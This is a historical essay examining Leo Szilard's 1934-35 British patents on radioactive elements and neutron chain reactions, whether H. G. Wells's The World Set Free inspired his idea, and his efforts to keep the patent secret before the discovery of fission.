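| 25 March 1934 | Enrico Fermi, in Rome, reports that neutrons do make elements radioactive |
| 28 June 1934 | Szilard files application 19157, on the chain reaction |
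| 4 July 1934 | Szilard files an addition to it |
| 9 April 1935 | Szilard files the complete specification |
| 12 December 1935 | The Patent Office issues GB 440,023, on radioactive elements |
| March 1936 | The Patent Office accepts GB 630,726, on the chain reaction, and seals it |
| 28 September 1949 | The Patent Office publishes GB 630,726 |

Szilard had assigned the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it out of print, because he feared its use in war.

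### What the open patent covers

GB 440,023 is about making radioactive elements with neutrons. Curie and Joliot had just discovered that alpha particles could make some light elements radioactive, and Szilard wanted to use neutrons because they work on heavy elements too. In one of his arrangements, an electrical tube fires nuclei of heavy hydrogen (deuterium, which British physicists then called diplogen) at a target containing deuterium or lithium. The collisions produce neutrons, which enter a thick layer of the element to be made radioactive. He hoped to make products with half-lives of more than a day. Those already known had half-lives of a few hours at most.

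*Process of Producing Radio-Active Elements* (Szilard, 1939), the American version of this patent, claims priority from the British date of 12 March 1934. It describes using neutrons to make natural elements radioactive, with a lithium target as one way of producing the neutrons.

The most useful part is a trick for separating the product, now called the Szilard-Chalmers method. When an iodine atom captures a neutron, it becomes radioactive iodine, which cannot be chemically separated from ordinary iodine. Szilard proposed irradiating a compound of iodine instead of the pure element. The capture jolts the atom so hard that it breaks out of its molecule, and a chemist can then collect the loose atoms, which are mostly radioactive. Chemists still use this method.

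He also proposed a way of getting energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons who has criticised the patents, doubted that Szilard meant anything here beyond ordinary collisions in a beam. The typescript supports Dannen, who credits Szilard with the idea. Szilard explained that a nucleus shot into cold deuterium usually loses its energy to electrons. If the whole space were hot enough, the electrons would keep returning that energy to the nuclei, and a fraction of a second of heat would be enough. He suggested discharging an electric condenser through deuterium or a compound of lithium and hydrogen. Fusion researchers still use this argument for heating the fuel as a whole, though the equipment he had in mind was far too weak.

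The open patent was legally weak. In 1949 Szilard was seeking compensation for his British rights, since the patent's first claim appeared to cover every radioactive isotope that Britain made in its reactors. Perrin (1949), an official in the atomic energy division of the Ministry of Supply, told him that this claim only stated a problem and went no further than Curie and Joliot's letter in *Nature*. Szilard had demonstrated his method only for iodine. The government had an interest in not paying him, but A.A. Thornton & Co. (1949), advising Szilard's side, also wrote to George Meier, who was handling the matter for him, that they could find no patentable invention in the specification.

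In letters to Meier that May and June, Szilard had outlined new claims for the patent, including one that named uranium and thorium. Perrin objected in August that the specification mentions them only as ingredients in a mixture of many elements. The typescript does describe such a mixture. Szilard proposed to expose all the suitable elements to neutrons together, including uranium and thorium, just to show that some of them become radioactive.

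### Chains with double neutrons

The sealed patent, GB 630,726, which people mean when they say Szilard patented the atomic bomb, describes machinery that resembles a power station. An electrical tube sends neutrons into a hollow ball of reacting material, pumps push water or mercury through pipes in the ball, and the hot liquid heats a boiler. Escaping neutrons make an outer layer of another element radioactive to store energy. Szilard even proposed starting the reaction with X-rays so that the ball would need no opening through which neutrons could leak.

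All this leaves out the fuel, and Szilard's main proposal for it was strange. He assumed that neutrons could stick together in pairs. A beryllium nucleus would take in one neutron and send out a pair, and a carbon nucleus would take in the pair and send out one neutron:

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron
carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

The two steps together leave one neutron, which can strike another beryllium nucleus. The first step absorbs about 1.7 million electronvolts and the second releases about 4.9 million, so each round would yield about 3.3 million. That is roughly a sixtieth of the energy of one fission, but about 330,000 times what a molecule of TNT releases.

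Physicists have never found a stable double neutron, but the scheme has a worse fault. Its chain is linear, so each link produces only one new link and the number of neutrons never grows. At best *k* is exactly 1, and losing any neutron brings it below 1. A linear chain has no critical mass because no amount of material can prevent every neutron from escaping or being lost to other reactions. If one neutron in a hundred were lost at each step, a source neutron would start a chain of about a hundred links before the reaction ended. Someone would have to keep producing source neutrons, the same obstacle atomic energy had faced before 1933.

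In a branching chain, the other sort, each link starts more than one new link, as in the doubling table. Szilard knew the difference. His equation for the critical thickness assumes a branching chain, and he knew that leaks matter most when nothing multiplies the neutrons. To remedy this in the double-neutron scheme, he proposed adding a "multiplicator", an element that would split some of the double neutrons in two. The specification also contains a direct branching reaction, in which beryllium releases two separate neutrons, but this is the reaction that the energy balance rules out.

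The typescript describes another kind of chain that meets the energy requirement. An element captures a neutron and emits radiation, the radiation knocks a neutron out of a second element, and the first element captures that neutron. A capture commonly releases six to eight million electronvolts, which is enough, if suitably divided, to free several neutrons from beryllium. But the radiation nearly always loses its energy to electrons before it can free a neutron.

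Szilard's complete specification of April 1935 relied more on heavy neutrons than his ideas of a year earlier, which had been closer to the truth. He wrote that two isotopes of the neutron were essential for a chain reaction, and he suggested that groups of four also existed.

### The passage about uranium and thorium

The application of 12 March 1934 briefly discussed "pure neutron chains", made up of ordinary single neutrons. Szilard wrote that they were possible only in a metastable element, one with enough mass to release energy when it breaks into parts. He gave uranium and thorium as examples, and said that their emission of alpha particles shows they are metastable. He thought other elements might be metastable without this sign.

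The passage does not appear in GB 630,726 as issued. A New York Review of Books review of a Szilard biography quotes it as part of the patent he gave to the Admiralty and calls that patent prescient. The praise is understandable because physicists sustained the first chain reaction in uranium in 1942, and thorium also undergoes fission, though only when fast neutrons hit it.

But Szilard had not predicted fission, and his test does not single out uranium. Under Smyth's rule about binding, nuclei of middling weight are the most tightly bound, so nearly any heavy nucleus, including gold and lead, would release energy if it split into two such pieces. A chain reaction also requires that a neutron can cause the split and that the split releases more neutrons. Emitting alpha particles is not a sign of either property. Radium, for example, emits them much faster than uranium but is no use as bomb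 material.

It is not clear who removed the passage. In the introduction to the patents in Szilard's collected papers, Julius Tabin wrote that Szilard split off the chain reaction from the March application and put it into the later one in a modified form. Wellerstein takes this to mean that Szilard dropped the passage himself. Dannen replied that the complete specification still included single-neutron chains when Szilard filed it in April 1935, and he suspects that an examiner ruled them out later. In the queries in Bowstead's list, the examiner asked about undefined words, wrong symbols and the critical thickness, and did not mention uranium or neutron chains. But these queries concern the applications from May to September, so they do not settle the matter. Dannen tried to get the official file, but the British government could not find it.

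### Did he patent the bomb?

Some popular accounts say that Szilard invented the atomic bomb. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history and design of nuclear weapons, calls him its legally recognised inventor because of his patent application of 4 July 1934. It also dates his idea to 1932, a year too early. *Leo Szilard*, a page by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, says more cautiously that he saw in 1933 that a bomb might be possible if the right element existed.

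Wellerstein argues that the patent describes no bomb and hardly describes a reactor. Szilard had no evidence that any element would do what he needed. One of his reactions absorbs energy, others depend on particles that nobody had observed, and the linear chain would at best have slightly magnified the energy put into it. Wellerstein thinks a physicist who read the specification in 1935 would have been right to set it aside. People now see a reactor in it because they know about fission and pick out the parts that fit.

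Dannen thinks this judges Szilard by the wrong standard. Double neutrons were a reasonable guess in 1934, since Rutherford had suggested them in 1920, in the same talk in which he predicted the neutron. The beryllium reaction should have released energy according to the best masses then in print. Some of the patent's vagueness is there because inventors draft patents broadly so that competitors cannot avoid them with a small change. Dannen also credits Szilard for listing uranium, along with beryllium and bromine, as a likely element for a chain. Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 but thought he had made heavier elements and missed the fission.

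Dannen and Wellerstein disagree most sharply about the explosion. Dannen quotes Szilard's sentence about exceeding the critical value, which the Nuclear Museum (2014) dates to the July 1934 amendment, and says that this is how a nuclear weapon works. Wellerstein replies that Szilard could not have known whether his reactions would be fast enough to release much energy before the material came apart.

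Szilard's sentence is correct and follows from an equation he had worked out properly. This was a discovery about chain reactions in general. But the equation describes a steady state and does not give the time a growing chain takes to double, and without that time nobody can tell a bomb from a lump that overheats and bursts. He also had no material that would sustain a chain reaction. He knew that exceeding the critical size would be dangerous, but he had no design for a weapon.

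Wellerstein's argument about the reactor is stronger. Perrin, who wrote with full knowledge of fission, believed that the secret application relied on isotopes still unsupported by evidence, and he told Szilard that the patent would be legally invalid. Szilard's later work shows what was missing in 1934. In a draft dated March 1943, Szilard (1943) described a chain reaction in a system with a heavy element that undergoes fission, such as natural uranium, and a light element that slows the neutrons down. In 1934 he knew that substances containing hydrogen slow neutrons, and he had proposed putting water around the ball. But he did not know about fission, and in his scheme double neutrons took its place.

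Dannen is more convincing about the physicists of the time. They had not read the applications, so they could not have rejected them for their errors. Szilard recalled that he could not interest G. P. Thomson or Patrick Blackett in a chain reaction, and Dannen thinks most physicists did not believe that atomic power was physically possible. Wellerstein agrees with Dannen that Szilard's 1934 work proved useful after the discovery of fission in December 1938. When Szilard heard about fission the next month, he already knew to ask whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, and how many.

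## Did the novel give Szilard the idea?

Szilard wrote or talked about *The World Set Free* several times between 1934 and his death in 1964. Only the first of these accounts dates from close to the events. In the later ones he denied that the novel had set him thinking.

### The letter to Sir Hugo Hirst

On 17 March 1934, five days after he filed his first patent application, Szilard sent the novel to Sir Hugo Hirst, who was on holiday in Cannes. Hirst ran Britain's General Electric Company, which was unrelated to the American firm of the same name. The covering letter is in Szilard's correspondence with the firm (General Electric Company, 1934).

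Szilard recommended the first three paragraphs of the chapter "The New Source of Energy" and called the rest of the book "rather boring". He thought it remarkable that Wells had written those pages in 1914. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he added, borrowing a word Rutherford had used for atomic power six months earlier. But he said he had reason to believe that writers might forecast the industrial uses of the new physics more accurately than scientists. He granted that physicists had conclusive arguments that nobody could yet create new sources of energy for industry, but he was not sure that they weren't missing the point.

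The chapter he recommended opens with Holsten inducing radioactivity and releasing atomic energy in 1933. Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot had announced artificial radioactivity only two months before Szilard wrote, so Wells had missed the date of that discovery by only weeks. This is probably why Szilard went back to the book. He may have meant more than three paragraphs in the English sense, because a German *Paragraph* is a numbered section, the novel's chapters have numbered sections, and he was asking Hirst to read "a few pages".

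Szilard was trying to interest a businessman in a source of power, which limits how much we can infer from his verdict on the rest of the novel. In 1960 he remembered the book as extremely vivid and realistic up to the destruction of the cities. He may have changed his mind by then, but in 1934 he was looking for industrial backing and had little reason to recommend chapters about burning capitals, and his letter doesn't mention bombs.

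Hirst's firm did not take up the idea. In April Hirst's colleague A. H. Railing reminded Szilard that they had left the matter vague until he could be more definite. In June Szilard proposed something more modest, an artificial substitute for radium in medicine. The firm's laboratories rejected it in July as neither new nor practical, estimating that it would take ten million million accelerated particles to make one radioactive atom. Szilard replied that they were wrong by a factor of at least ten million, and added that he and Railing had discussed much more far-reaching uses of nuclear physics.

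William Lanouette, Szilard's biographer, tells a livelier version in the Nuclear Museum's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), in which Szilard tells the head of the company that he has a power source that will make coal and oil obsolete. Szilard wrote nothing so blunt in the letters, though he may have spoken less carefully.

The letter to Hirst is good evidence that by March 1934 Szilard thought the novel might come true. But he had already thought of the chain reaction and filed an application that included it, so the letter cannot show whether the novel helped him think of it.

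### What he remembered after Hiroshima

Szilard's next testimony came twelve years later, after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. In *Creative Intelligence and Society*, a lecture dated 31 July 1946, Szilard (1946) said that Wells had predicted artificial radioactivity, atomic power, atomic bombs and a world government, and that all of these predictions might yet come true. He said he had happened to read the book in 1932, when he had no notion that it had much to do with reality. It first occurred to him in October 1933 that somebody could in fact release atomic energy.

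Szilard spent a year in hospital in 1960, and his wife sometimes taped his interviews with visitors. On these tapes he said that Wells's novel had made "a very great impression" on him but that he had regarded it only as fiction. He said it had not made him wonder whether such things could happen, and he had not been working in nuclear physics. He wrote much the same in the book draft of that period in *England 1933-1938*, recalling that he had not thought of the novel as a prophecy that might come true.

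These statements are consistent with one another and with the letter to Hirst. Szilard could have read the novel as fiction in 1932, had his idea in 1933, and returned to the novel in 1934, when his idea made it believable as a forecast.

Szilard misremembered some details, placing Brissago in Italy and dating Curie and Joliot's discovery to 1933, though they announced it in January 1934. The second error makes Wells's prediction look perfect. This is some evidence that Szilard was honest about the novel's influence, since he was willing to overstate its coincidence with real life but still denied that it had started him off. Inventors have a motive to keep the credit, but Szilard brought up Wells without being asked and publicly praised his foresight.

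A more serious difficulty is that people often cannot tell where their ideas come from. Szilard could report only what he noticed, so he could not rule out that a book that had impressed him so much had made him quicker to react when the subject came up again.

One sentence on the 1960 tape is the closest Szilard came to saying that he had Wells in mind when he had the idea. After describing the novel and a conversation with Otto Mandl, who had published Wells in German, he said that he thought no more about either of them "until I found myself in London" around the time of Rutherford's speech. Taken literally, this means that the speech brought the novel back to mind. But he may only have been moving on to the next part of the story, as people do when they talk without a script.

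### Rutherford at Leicester

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford opened a discussion of atomic transmutation at the British Association for the Advancement of Science meeting in Leicester. He had opened a similar discussion there in 1907, when Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of the older generation, was still unconvinced that radium atoms turn into other atoms. Rutherford reviewed the progress made since then and warned people not to expect power from transmutation.

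Reporters and biographers worded this warning in different ways:

- *Nature* summarised it five days later as a timely word of warning that such hopes were "the merest moonshine".
- A cable from London, which New Zealanders could read in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) two days after the speech, reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.
- A. S. Eve's biography of Rutherford (1939) has him saying that people could not control atomic energy to any commercial value, and that he believed they were not likely ever to do so. The passage does not include the word "moonshine".
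- A version that historians often quote limits the remark to the means and the knowledge then available.
- Szilard remembered Rutherford dismissing anyone who talked about releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale.

Szilard proved Eve's version wrong, but the limited version would have given him nothing to refute, since he was about to propose a new means.

Szilard said that he read Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. Most accounts take the paper to be *The Times*, whose report is described in the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013), an article marking eighty years since the idea. In the *Times* report, Rutherford dismissed proton beams as a source of power. The report also briefly mentioned that neutrons could transmute nuclei, but left the impression that Rutherford preferred protons because a machine can accelerate them. If Szilard read this report, it gave him both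 the problem of getting power from the atom and the particle that would solve it, the neutron.

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford understood the possibilities better than the famous remark suggests, according to *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction.

Rutherford's speech also shows that a physicist like Szilard did not need Wells's novel in 1933 to learn that others wanted atomic energy. The hope was common enough for Rutherford to think it worth attacking, and in Eve's version he complained that the people who held it had talked a lot of nonsense.

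### The street crossing

Szilard said he was waiting at a red light on Southampton Row, near his hotel in Bloomsbury, when he found the flaw in Rutherford's argument. He told the story at least four times, with different details.

| Testimony | When the idea came | Time since Rutherford's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture, July 1946 | October 1933, as he waited for the light to change | a week or two |
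| Tape, 1960 | as the light turned green and he crossed | he gave no interval |
| Book draft, about 1960 | autumn 1933, as he strolled through the streets | he gave no interval |
| Draft, 9 May 1963 | as the light turned green and he crossed | the same day that he read about it |

The lecture is slightly inconsistent, because a week or two after the Leicester meeting falls in late September. In one raw transcript of the 1960 tape, Szilard says the meeting "must have been August or September or October 1933". The published text gives only September, so the certainty about the month came from an editor.

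The best-known account is *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Rhodes puts the crossing on the morning of Tuesday 12 September, the day after the speech, and describes the weather. That date is right only if Szilard had the idea on the day he read the newspaper, as he wrote in 1963 in the last of the four accounts. The American Nuclear Society, which adapted its article from Rhodes, moved the crossing to the afternoon. Lanouette writes that Szilard first walked around the squares of Bloomsbury for a week or two, as in the 1946 lecture. Friends thought the story must be partly legend because Szilard never stopped for red lights.

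Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, mentions the disputes over the date and reprints the words that Rhodes attributes to Szilard. The quotation combines two documents. The description of an element that emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs comes from the 1960 tape, and the ending, about constructing atomic bombs, comes from the book draft. On the tape, Szilard did not mention bombs when he described the crossing. The claim that he thought of them at the kerb therefore rests on the draft, which he wrote some 27 years after the event.

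If Szilard had the idea within hours of reading the newspaper, Rutherford's remark is almost enough to explain it. If he walked and pondered for a week or two, he had more opportunity to remember other things, including Wells's novel.

In the 1963 draft Szilard explained that the remark stuck because experts who announced that something could not be done had always irritated him, so he asked himself how Rutherford could turn out to be wrong. Lanouette also says Szilard was annoyed, and adds that he didn't know what "moonshine" meant. If so, he had learned by March, when he used the word in a joke to Hirst.

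### Neutrons and chemical chains

In the 1946 lecture, Szilard explained his reasoning. Neutrons, unlike alpha particles, do not lose energy to electrons, so they can keep going until they meet a nucleus they can react with. If some element captured neutrons and emitted more of them, the result would be "something like a chain reaction".

Nobody could have taken the first steps before Chadwick discovered the neutron, a year and a half earlier. The last step, the chain reaction, was already a familiar idea in chemistry.

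In the 1910s German chemists had studied a mixture of hydrogen and chlorine, which reacts violently in light. A single packet of light could produce up to about a million molecules of hydrogen chloride. Walther Nernst explained this in 1918. The light splits a chlorine molecule into two atoms, and each of them starts a cycle:

Cl + H₂ → HCl + H
H + Cl₂ → HCl + Cl

The second reaction replaces the chlorine atom that the first one used, and the cycle begins again. This is a linear chain, like the double-neutron scheme that Szilard patented.

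By the early 1930s chemists also knew about branching chains. When hydrogen burns in oxygen, one free hydrogen atom can lead to three:

H + O₂ → OH + O
O + H₂ → OH + H
2 OH + 2 H₂ → 2 H₂O + 2 H

The number of free atoms then grows and the gas can explode. Nikolai Semenov in Leningrad and Cyril Hinshelwood in Oxford worked out the theory in the late 1920s. They found that such a mixture may fail to ignite in a small vessel but explode in a larger one at the same pressure, because in the small vessel too many of the free atoms and fragments reach the walls, where they stop reacting. Szilard made the same argument about a lump of metal too small to hold its neutrons.

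Szilard had good opportunities to learn all this. Nernst was one of the professors at the weekly physics colloquium Szilard attended in Berlin. Szilard's friend Michael Polanyi, who studied the speed of chemical reactions, directed a division of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry there. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* attributes the concept to an exchange of ideas between disciplines, whereas Rhodes describes a sudden vision.

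But Szilard never said that he took the idea from chemistry. He mentioned chemical chains when explaining why he later took his proposal to a chemist, after the physicists had shown no enthusiasm. He gave hydrogen and chlorine as his example, and in the raw transcript of the tape he remarked that a chemical chain doesn't resemble a nuclear one. The evidence for chemistry is circumstantial, consisting of the name he chose, the people he knew and the similarity of the arguments. Still, the chemical argument is closer to his than anything in Wells, whose "inducive" never multiplies into an explosion.

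### Otto Mandl and the journey into space

In 1932, the year he read the novel, Szilard had a conversation in Berlin with Otto Mandl that he still remembered in detail in 1960. Mandl was an Austrian who had become a wealthy timber merchant in England. He had discovered Wells before anyone had translated him into German, and had acquired the exclusive right to publish his books in German. His timber business had since gone wrong, and he was back in Berlin.

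Mandl told Szilard that he knew how to save mankind from a series of wars that could destroy it. He thought people have a heroic streak and are not satisfied by a happy, idyllic life because they need to fight and face danger. He concluded that mankind should set itself the task of leaving the Earth, which would give its energies an outlet other than war.

Szilard answered that this was new to him and that he wasn't sure he agreed. But he said that if he ever decided mankind needed this, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system.

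Szilard's widow, who edited the tapes, later showed this passage to Mandl's widow, the pianist Lili Kraus. Kraus remembered discussions of this kind very well and said, "Every word is true." Her statement is some evidence for Szilard's account, though she had read it first.

The conversation complicates Szilard's claim that the novel had not started him thinking. In 1932 he could already explain what atomic energy would be good for and which branch of physics would provide it. Professor Rufus, in the novel, also talks of using atomic energy to reach the stars, so Szilard may have had the book in mind. He did not say whether he had read it before the conversation. He also did not tell Mandl that anyone could release the energy. His answer was conditional, and he did not act on it for more than a year.

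Szilard's interest in splitting atoms also began before 1932. According to the New York Review of Books, he filed patents for two machines that fire charged particles at atoms, a linear accelerator in 1928 and a cyclotron in 1929, before other physicists had begun to build them. He had done no research in nuclear physics when he read Wells, but he had already been inventing equipment for it.

Some accounts give Wells a more direct role. In the 2014 interview, Lanouette says that meeting Wells in London first got Szilard thinking about atomic energy and atomic bombs, and that the two men discussed the need for atomic energy to explore other planets.

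In 1928 Szilard read *The Open Conspiracy*, Wells's tract calling on scientifically minded industrialists and financiers to set up a world republic. In 1929, according to Rhodes, he visited Wells in London and made an offer for the right to publish his books in Central Europe. Rhodes adds that the meeting led to nothing further at the time and that Szilard had not yet come across *The World Set Free*.

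On the present evidence, Wells did not urge Szilard towards atomic energy, and the story that he did probably comes from a mix-up with Mandl. Both accounts have the same subject, Mandl was Wells's publisher, and Szilard had met him in London too. In his recollections, Szilard never attributed the conversation about space to Wells, and in 1946 he dated his first thought that atomic energy might be possible to 1933. Lanouette was speaking from memory, and his account conflicts with Szilard's own, which Kraus confirmed.

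### What the novel could have supplied

Popular accounts disagree about whether the novel inspired Szilard. According to the Nuclear Museum, it "triggered a fascination with atomic energy" in him. The BBC's *Was HG Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?* moves straight from his reading of the novel in 1932 to his solution at the traffic lights in 1933, which makes the novel look like the cause. An American Nuclear Society article says instead that Szilard saw the novel as mere fiction and that it did not inspire him. It credits Rutherford's challenge, Szilard's talks with Mandl and his fear of Nazi weapons.

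The American Nuclear Society is inconsistent. It accepts Szilard's word that the novel had not set him thinking, but he said at the same time that he had also stopped thinking about the conversation with Mandl. He also did not mention fearing a German bomb in September 1933 in his accounts of the idea.

People disagree about whether the novel inspired Szilard partly because "inspired" can mean that it gave him the mechanism of the chain reaction, the goal of releasing atomic energy, the belief that this was possible, or an understanding of the consequences.

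The evidence suggests that Szilard did not get the mechanism from the novel. Wells offered only the general idea of a decay that spreads by itself. Szilard's reasoning started from neutrons, which nobody knew of in 1913, and he never mentioned the novel's "inducive" in his accounts. Chemistry offered a much better model.

The evidence is mixed on whether the novel gave Szilard the goal of releasing atomic energy. The hope of atomic power was all around him, in Rutherford's speech and in popular science, and he had designed particle accelerators before he read the novel. The novel may have made the goal more vivid to him. The best support for the Nuclear Museum's claim is his answer to Mandl, which suggests that he was interested in atomic energy in 1932. But in the book draft he dated his "sort of obsession" with releasing the energy to his idea of 1933, so the novel's part in it is a guess.

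Szilard denied three times that the novel had made him believe in atomic energy, and the way his confidence changed supports his denial. His confidence rose when he thought of the neutron chain reaction and again when artificial radioactivity was discovered. In the 1946 lecture he recalled that it sank almost to nothing between 1935 and 1938, as he learned more nuclear physics and became an expert, "that is, a man who knows what cannot be done". His belief followed the physics, and the novel, which he had read earlier, did not sustain it. The letter to Hirst shows that he found Wells encouraging once he had his own reasons to believe in atomic energy.

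The evidence favours Wells on the last of the four, the sense of what atomic energy would mean. Szilard said on the 1960 tape that he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells", and gave this as his reason for keeping the patent secret. The BBC quotes him to the same effect. In 1934 he also used the novel to show Hirst what a new source of energy might do for industry.

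Lanouette goes further and says that Szilard's first reaction to his idea was "H. G. Wells, here we come." Szilard's own accounts of the crossing, from 1946 to 1963, contain no such line. The weaker claim is easier to defend. Szilard did not need the novel to see that a large enough mass could explode, because his equation showed this. But of the influences he named, only the novel described what would happen if countries at war had such a weapon.

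## What did the novel's warning lead Szilard to do between 1934 and 1939?

Despite Wells's picture of burning cities, Szilard spent most of the next five years trying to make a chain reaction work. For much of that time he also tried to stop other people from learning how.

In 1933, after helping to find posts for scholars who had fled Germany, Szilard was strongly tempted to leave physics for biology. The physiologist A. V. Hill offered to get him a job teaching it and suggested that he read up each lesson the day before. Szilard recalled that he stayed because the chain reaction and the discovery of artificial radioactivity had made physics too exciting to leave. He did not switch to biology until 1946.

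### The search for £2,000

Szilard first took the idea to physicists. He told Patrick Blackett that they ought to get a block of beryllium large enough to show whether it could sustain a chain reaction, although the metal was then almost unobtainable. Blackett replied that Szilard would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, but that perhaps in Russia a physicist could tell the government that they must make a chain reaction and get all the money he needed.

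Szilard then decided to test all ninety-two elements. The work would be boring, so he wanted to buy apparatus and hire somebody to do it. He took this plan to Chaim Weizmann, the Zionist leader, who was also a renowned chemist. Weizmann followed the argument and asked how much it would cost, and Szilard said £2,000 (about $10,000 at the time). Weizmann consulted Michael Polanyi, who thought that somebody ought to do the experiment, but Szilard heard nothing more. He met Weizmann again by chance in a Washington hotel in the autumn of 1945, after Hiroshima, and Weizmann told him that he had tried to raise the money and couldn't.

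The General Electric Company had turned Szilard down over efficiency. In August 1934 its laboratories explained that, at their figure of one useful particle for every ten million million, producing a stream of alpha particles of a million-millionth of an ampere would take several thousand kilowatts. The calculation is correct if that figure is. Such a stream is about three million alpha particles a second, so the machine would have to accelerate 3 × 10¹⁹ particles a second, a current of about five amperes. At a million volts that takes 5,000 kilowatts.

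Szilard's correction would have cut the 5,000 kilowatts to half a watt or less. He told the firm that the dispute mattered because he could not expect a full hearing for his larger plans if it thought his figures so unreliable. In October the laboratories apologised for another error, crediting Curie and Joliot with a discovery by Fermi, but did not change their decision.

According to Istvan Hargittai in *Physics World*, Szilard was later glad that he had not started the search in Britain, because success might have given Germany the bomb first. It is doubtful that he would have succeeded. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Katja Grace asked whether the research would have found fission earlier. Wellerstein said that the plan was not a terrible one, but that Szilard was better at ideas than at experiments and would have started far from uranium, with iridium, element 77. Wellerstein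 may have meant indium, element 49, which Szilard did study and which is even further from uranium.

### Experiments with borrowed radium

Szilard spent the spring of 1934 at the Strand Palace Hotel in London, thinking up experiments in the bath from about nine each morning until noon. That summer he called on the head of physics at St Bartholomew's Hospital, whom he hardly knew, and asked to use the hospital's radium while people were on holiday. The man agreed on condition that Szilard work with someone on the staff, so Szilard teamed up with T. A. Chalmers.

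In two months of work, Szilard and Chalmers developed the Szilard-Chalmers method and used radium's gamma rays to free neutrons from beryllium. The low speed of these neutrons later proved useful. Nearly all of radium's gamma rays carry less than 2.5 million electronvolts, and freeing a neutron from beryllium uses up 1.67 million of that, so the neutron comes out with well under one million. If these neutrons were fired at another element and faster ones came out, the faster ones had to come from that element. Szilard used this test on uranium five years later.

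Physicists discussed both results at an international conference in London that September, and within six months Oxford had offered Szilard a fellowship. He wrote to Polanyi that he would stay in England until one year before the war and then move to New York. People passed the letter around as a joke. He arrived in New York in January 1938, twenty months before the war began.

By then he was working on indium. When physicists bombarded it with neutrons, they found more radioactive products than they could account for, and Szilard suspected that the neutrons were splitting it. After two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, he concluded that they were not. A neutron can instead leave an indium nucleus in a long-lived excited state, which accounts for the extra activity.

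Reading Wells was not enough to keep Szilard going after indium, the last promising element, failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the chain-reaction patent, because he couldn't make the process work. In Berlin that week, Hahn and Strassmann were finishing the paper that announced their discovery of nuclear fission. Szilard cancelled his letter by telegram on 26 January 1939.

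### How to keep a patent secret

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, and in return the state publishes the invention. British law made an exception for weapons. Under Section 30 of the Patents and Designs Act of 1907, an inventor could assign an invention to the War Office or the Admiralty, with or without payment. If the department certified that the details should stay secret, the Patent Office sealed the specification instead of printing it. Szilard could therefore patent his idea without publishing it only by assigning it to one of these departments.

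The Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that the War Office rejected Szilard's offer on 8 October 1935 and that the Admiralty accepted it the following February. A copy of the War Office's letter among Szilard's papers confirms the refusal and its date, and shows that the War Office had already refused once. A firm acting for Szilard wrote again in September, and on the 27th he explained his ideas to the Director of Radiological Research at the department's research establishment in Woolwich. J. Coombes, the Director of Artillery, then confirmed the earlier decision, writing that he saw "no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as his department was concerned.

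Coombes gave no opinion on whether the invention would work. His answer was reasonable, since the specification relied on particles nobody had observed, and it left Szilard free to try another department. Some accounts, including Hargittai's, date the gift to the Admiralty to 1934, but in that year Szilard only filed the application.

Szilard had offered the government more than the patent it accepted. In 1936 he told John Cockcroft that he had also offered his patent on making radioactive elements with neutrons, but the department had declined it, so the Patent Office published it under his name. In letters to Cockcroft and Rutherford that May, he wrote that he did not regard the patents as his property and thought it wrong for physicists to profit from them. He called himself "a sort of self-appointed trustee" and asked that men such as Chadwick, Fermi and Joliot decide what should happen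 to the patents. He thought that if heavy neutrons existed, there might be an industrial revolution before long, and disinterested scientists could then use the patents to influence what he called a politically dangerous development ("socially dangerous" in an earlier version of the letter).

### Reasons for secrecy

Historians disagree about what Szilard hoped to achieve with the sealed patent. Barton Bernstein (1987), a Stanford historian, gives the usual explanation, that Szilard wanted to keep the idea from Hitler's scientists. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard never thought a patent would stop the Germans. By asking for secrecy, Szilard forced military and technical officials to examine the idea, and he hoped they would pay for research. Wellerstein also doubts that Szilard worried about Germany as much in 1934 as in 1939.

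The visit to Woolwich fits Wellerstein's explanation, since Szilard did get a hearing from the army's expert. But other letters suggest that secrecy was an aim in itself. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the physics historian Weart, draws on Szilard's papers and describes a scheme that Szilard sent in 1935 to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Physicists would share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. This would have shut out Germany four years before the war. Szilard also told Cockcroft that he had taken care to keep patents that mentioned heavy neutrons out of print, because those passages were either misleading or dangerous.

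Szilard gave more than one reason for fearing publication. He warned the British government that there was a small but real possibility of bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1957 he told Samuel Glasstone, who wrote textbooks on atomic energy, that he had been convinced people could use a chain reaction to cause violent explosions. Neither statement mentions Wells. The claim that the novel made him want secrecy comes from the 1960 tape, recorded a quarter of a century later. It is still believable, because he recommended the novel to Hirst within a week of filing his first application.

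Szilard's proposal to Lindemann resembles the secret association of wise men that Holsten considers and rejects in the novel. Szilard may have got the idea from Wells, but he didn't say so, and a physicist who feared a bomb could have thought of it without reading him.

British physicists disliked the proposal. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions Szilard had in mind, and suspected him of patenting for money. They also believed that secrecy would damage science by cutting off criticism, and Szilard's own work gave this objection some support. In January 1936 he made observations that he thought might involve a heavy neutron of mass four, a particle that physicists have never established exists. One implication seemed to him "rather frightening", so he decided not to publish and told Cockcroft that he still could not speak in public about slow neutrons.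 He asked to discuss the observations privately with Cockcroft and two colleagues, but anyone else who might have corrected him did not hear of them.

### A ten per cent chance

In early January 1939, Szilard visited his friend Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist, in hospital in Princeton. Wigner told him that Hahn had discovered fission. Szilard recalled that "all the things which H. G. Wells had predicted appeared suddenly real to me."

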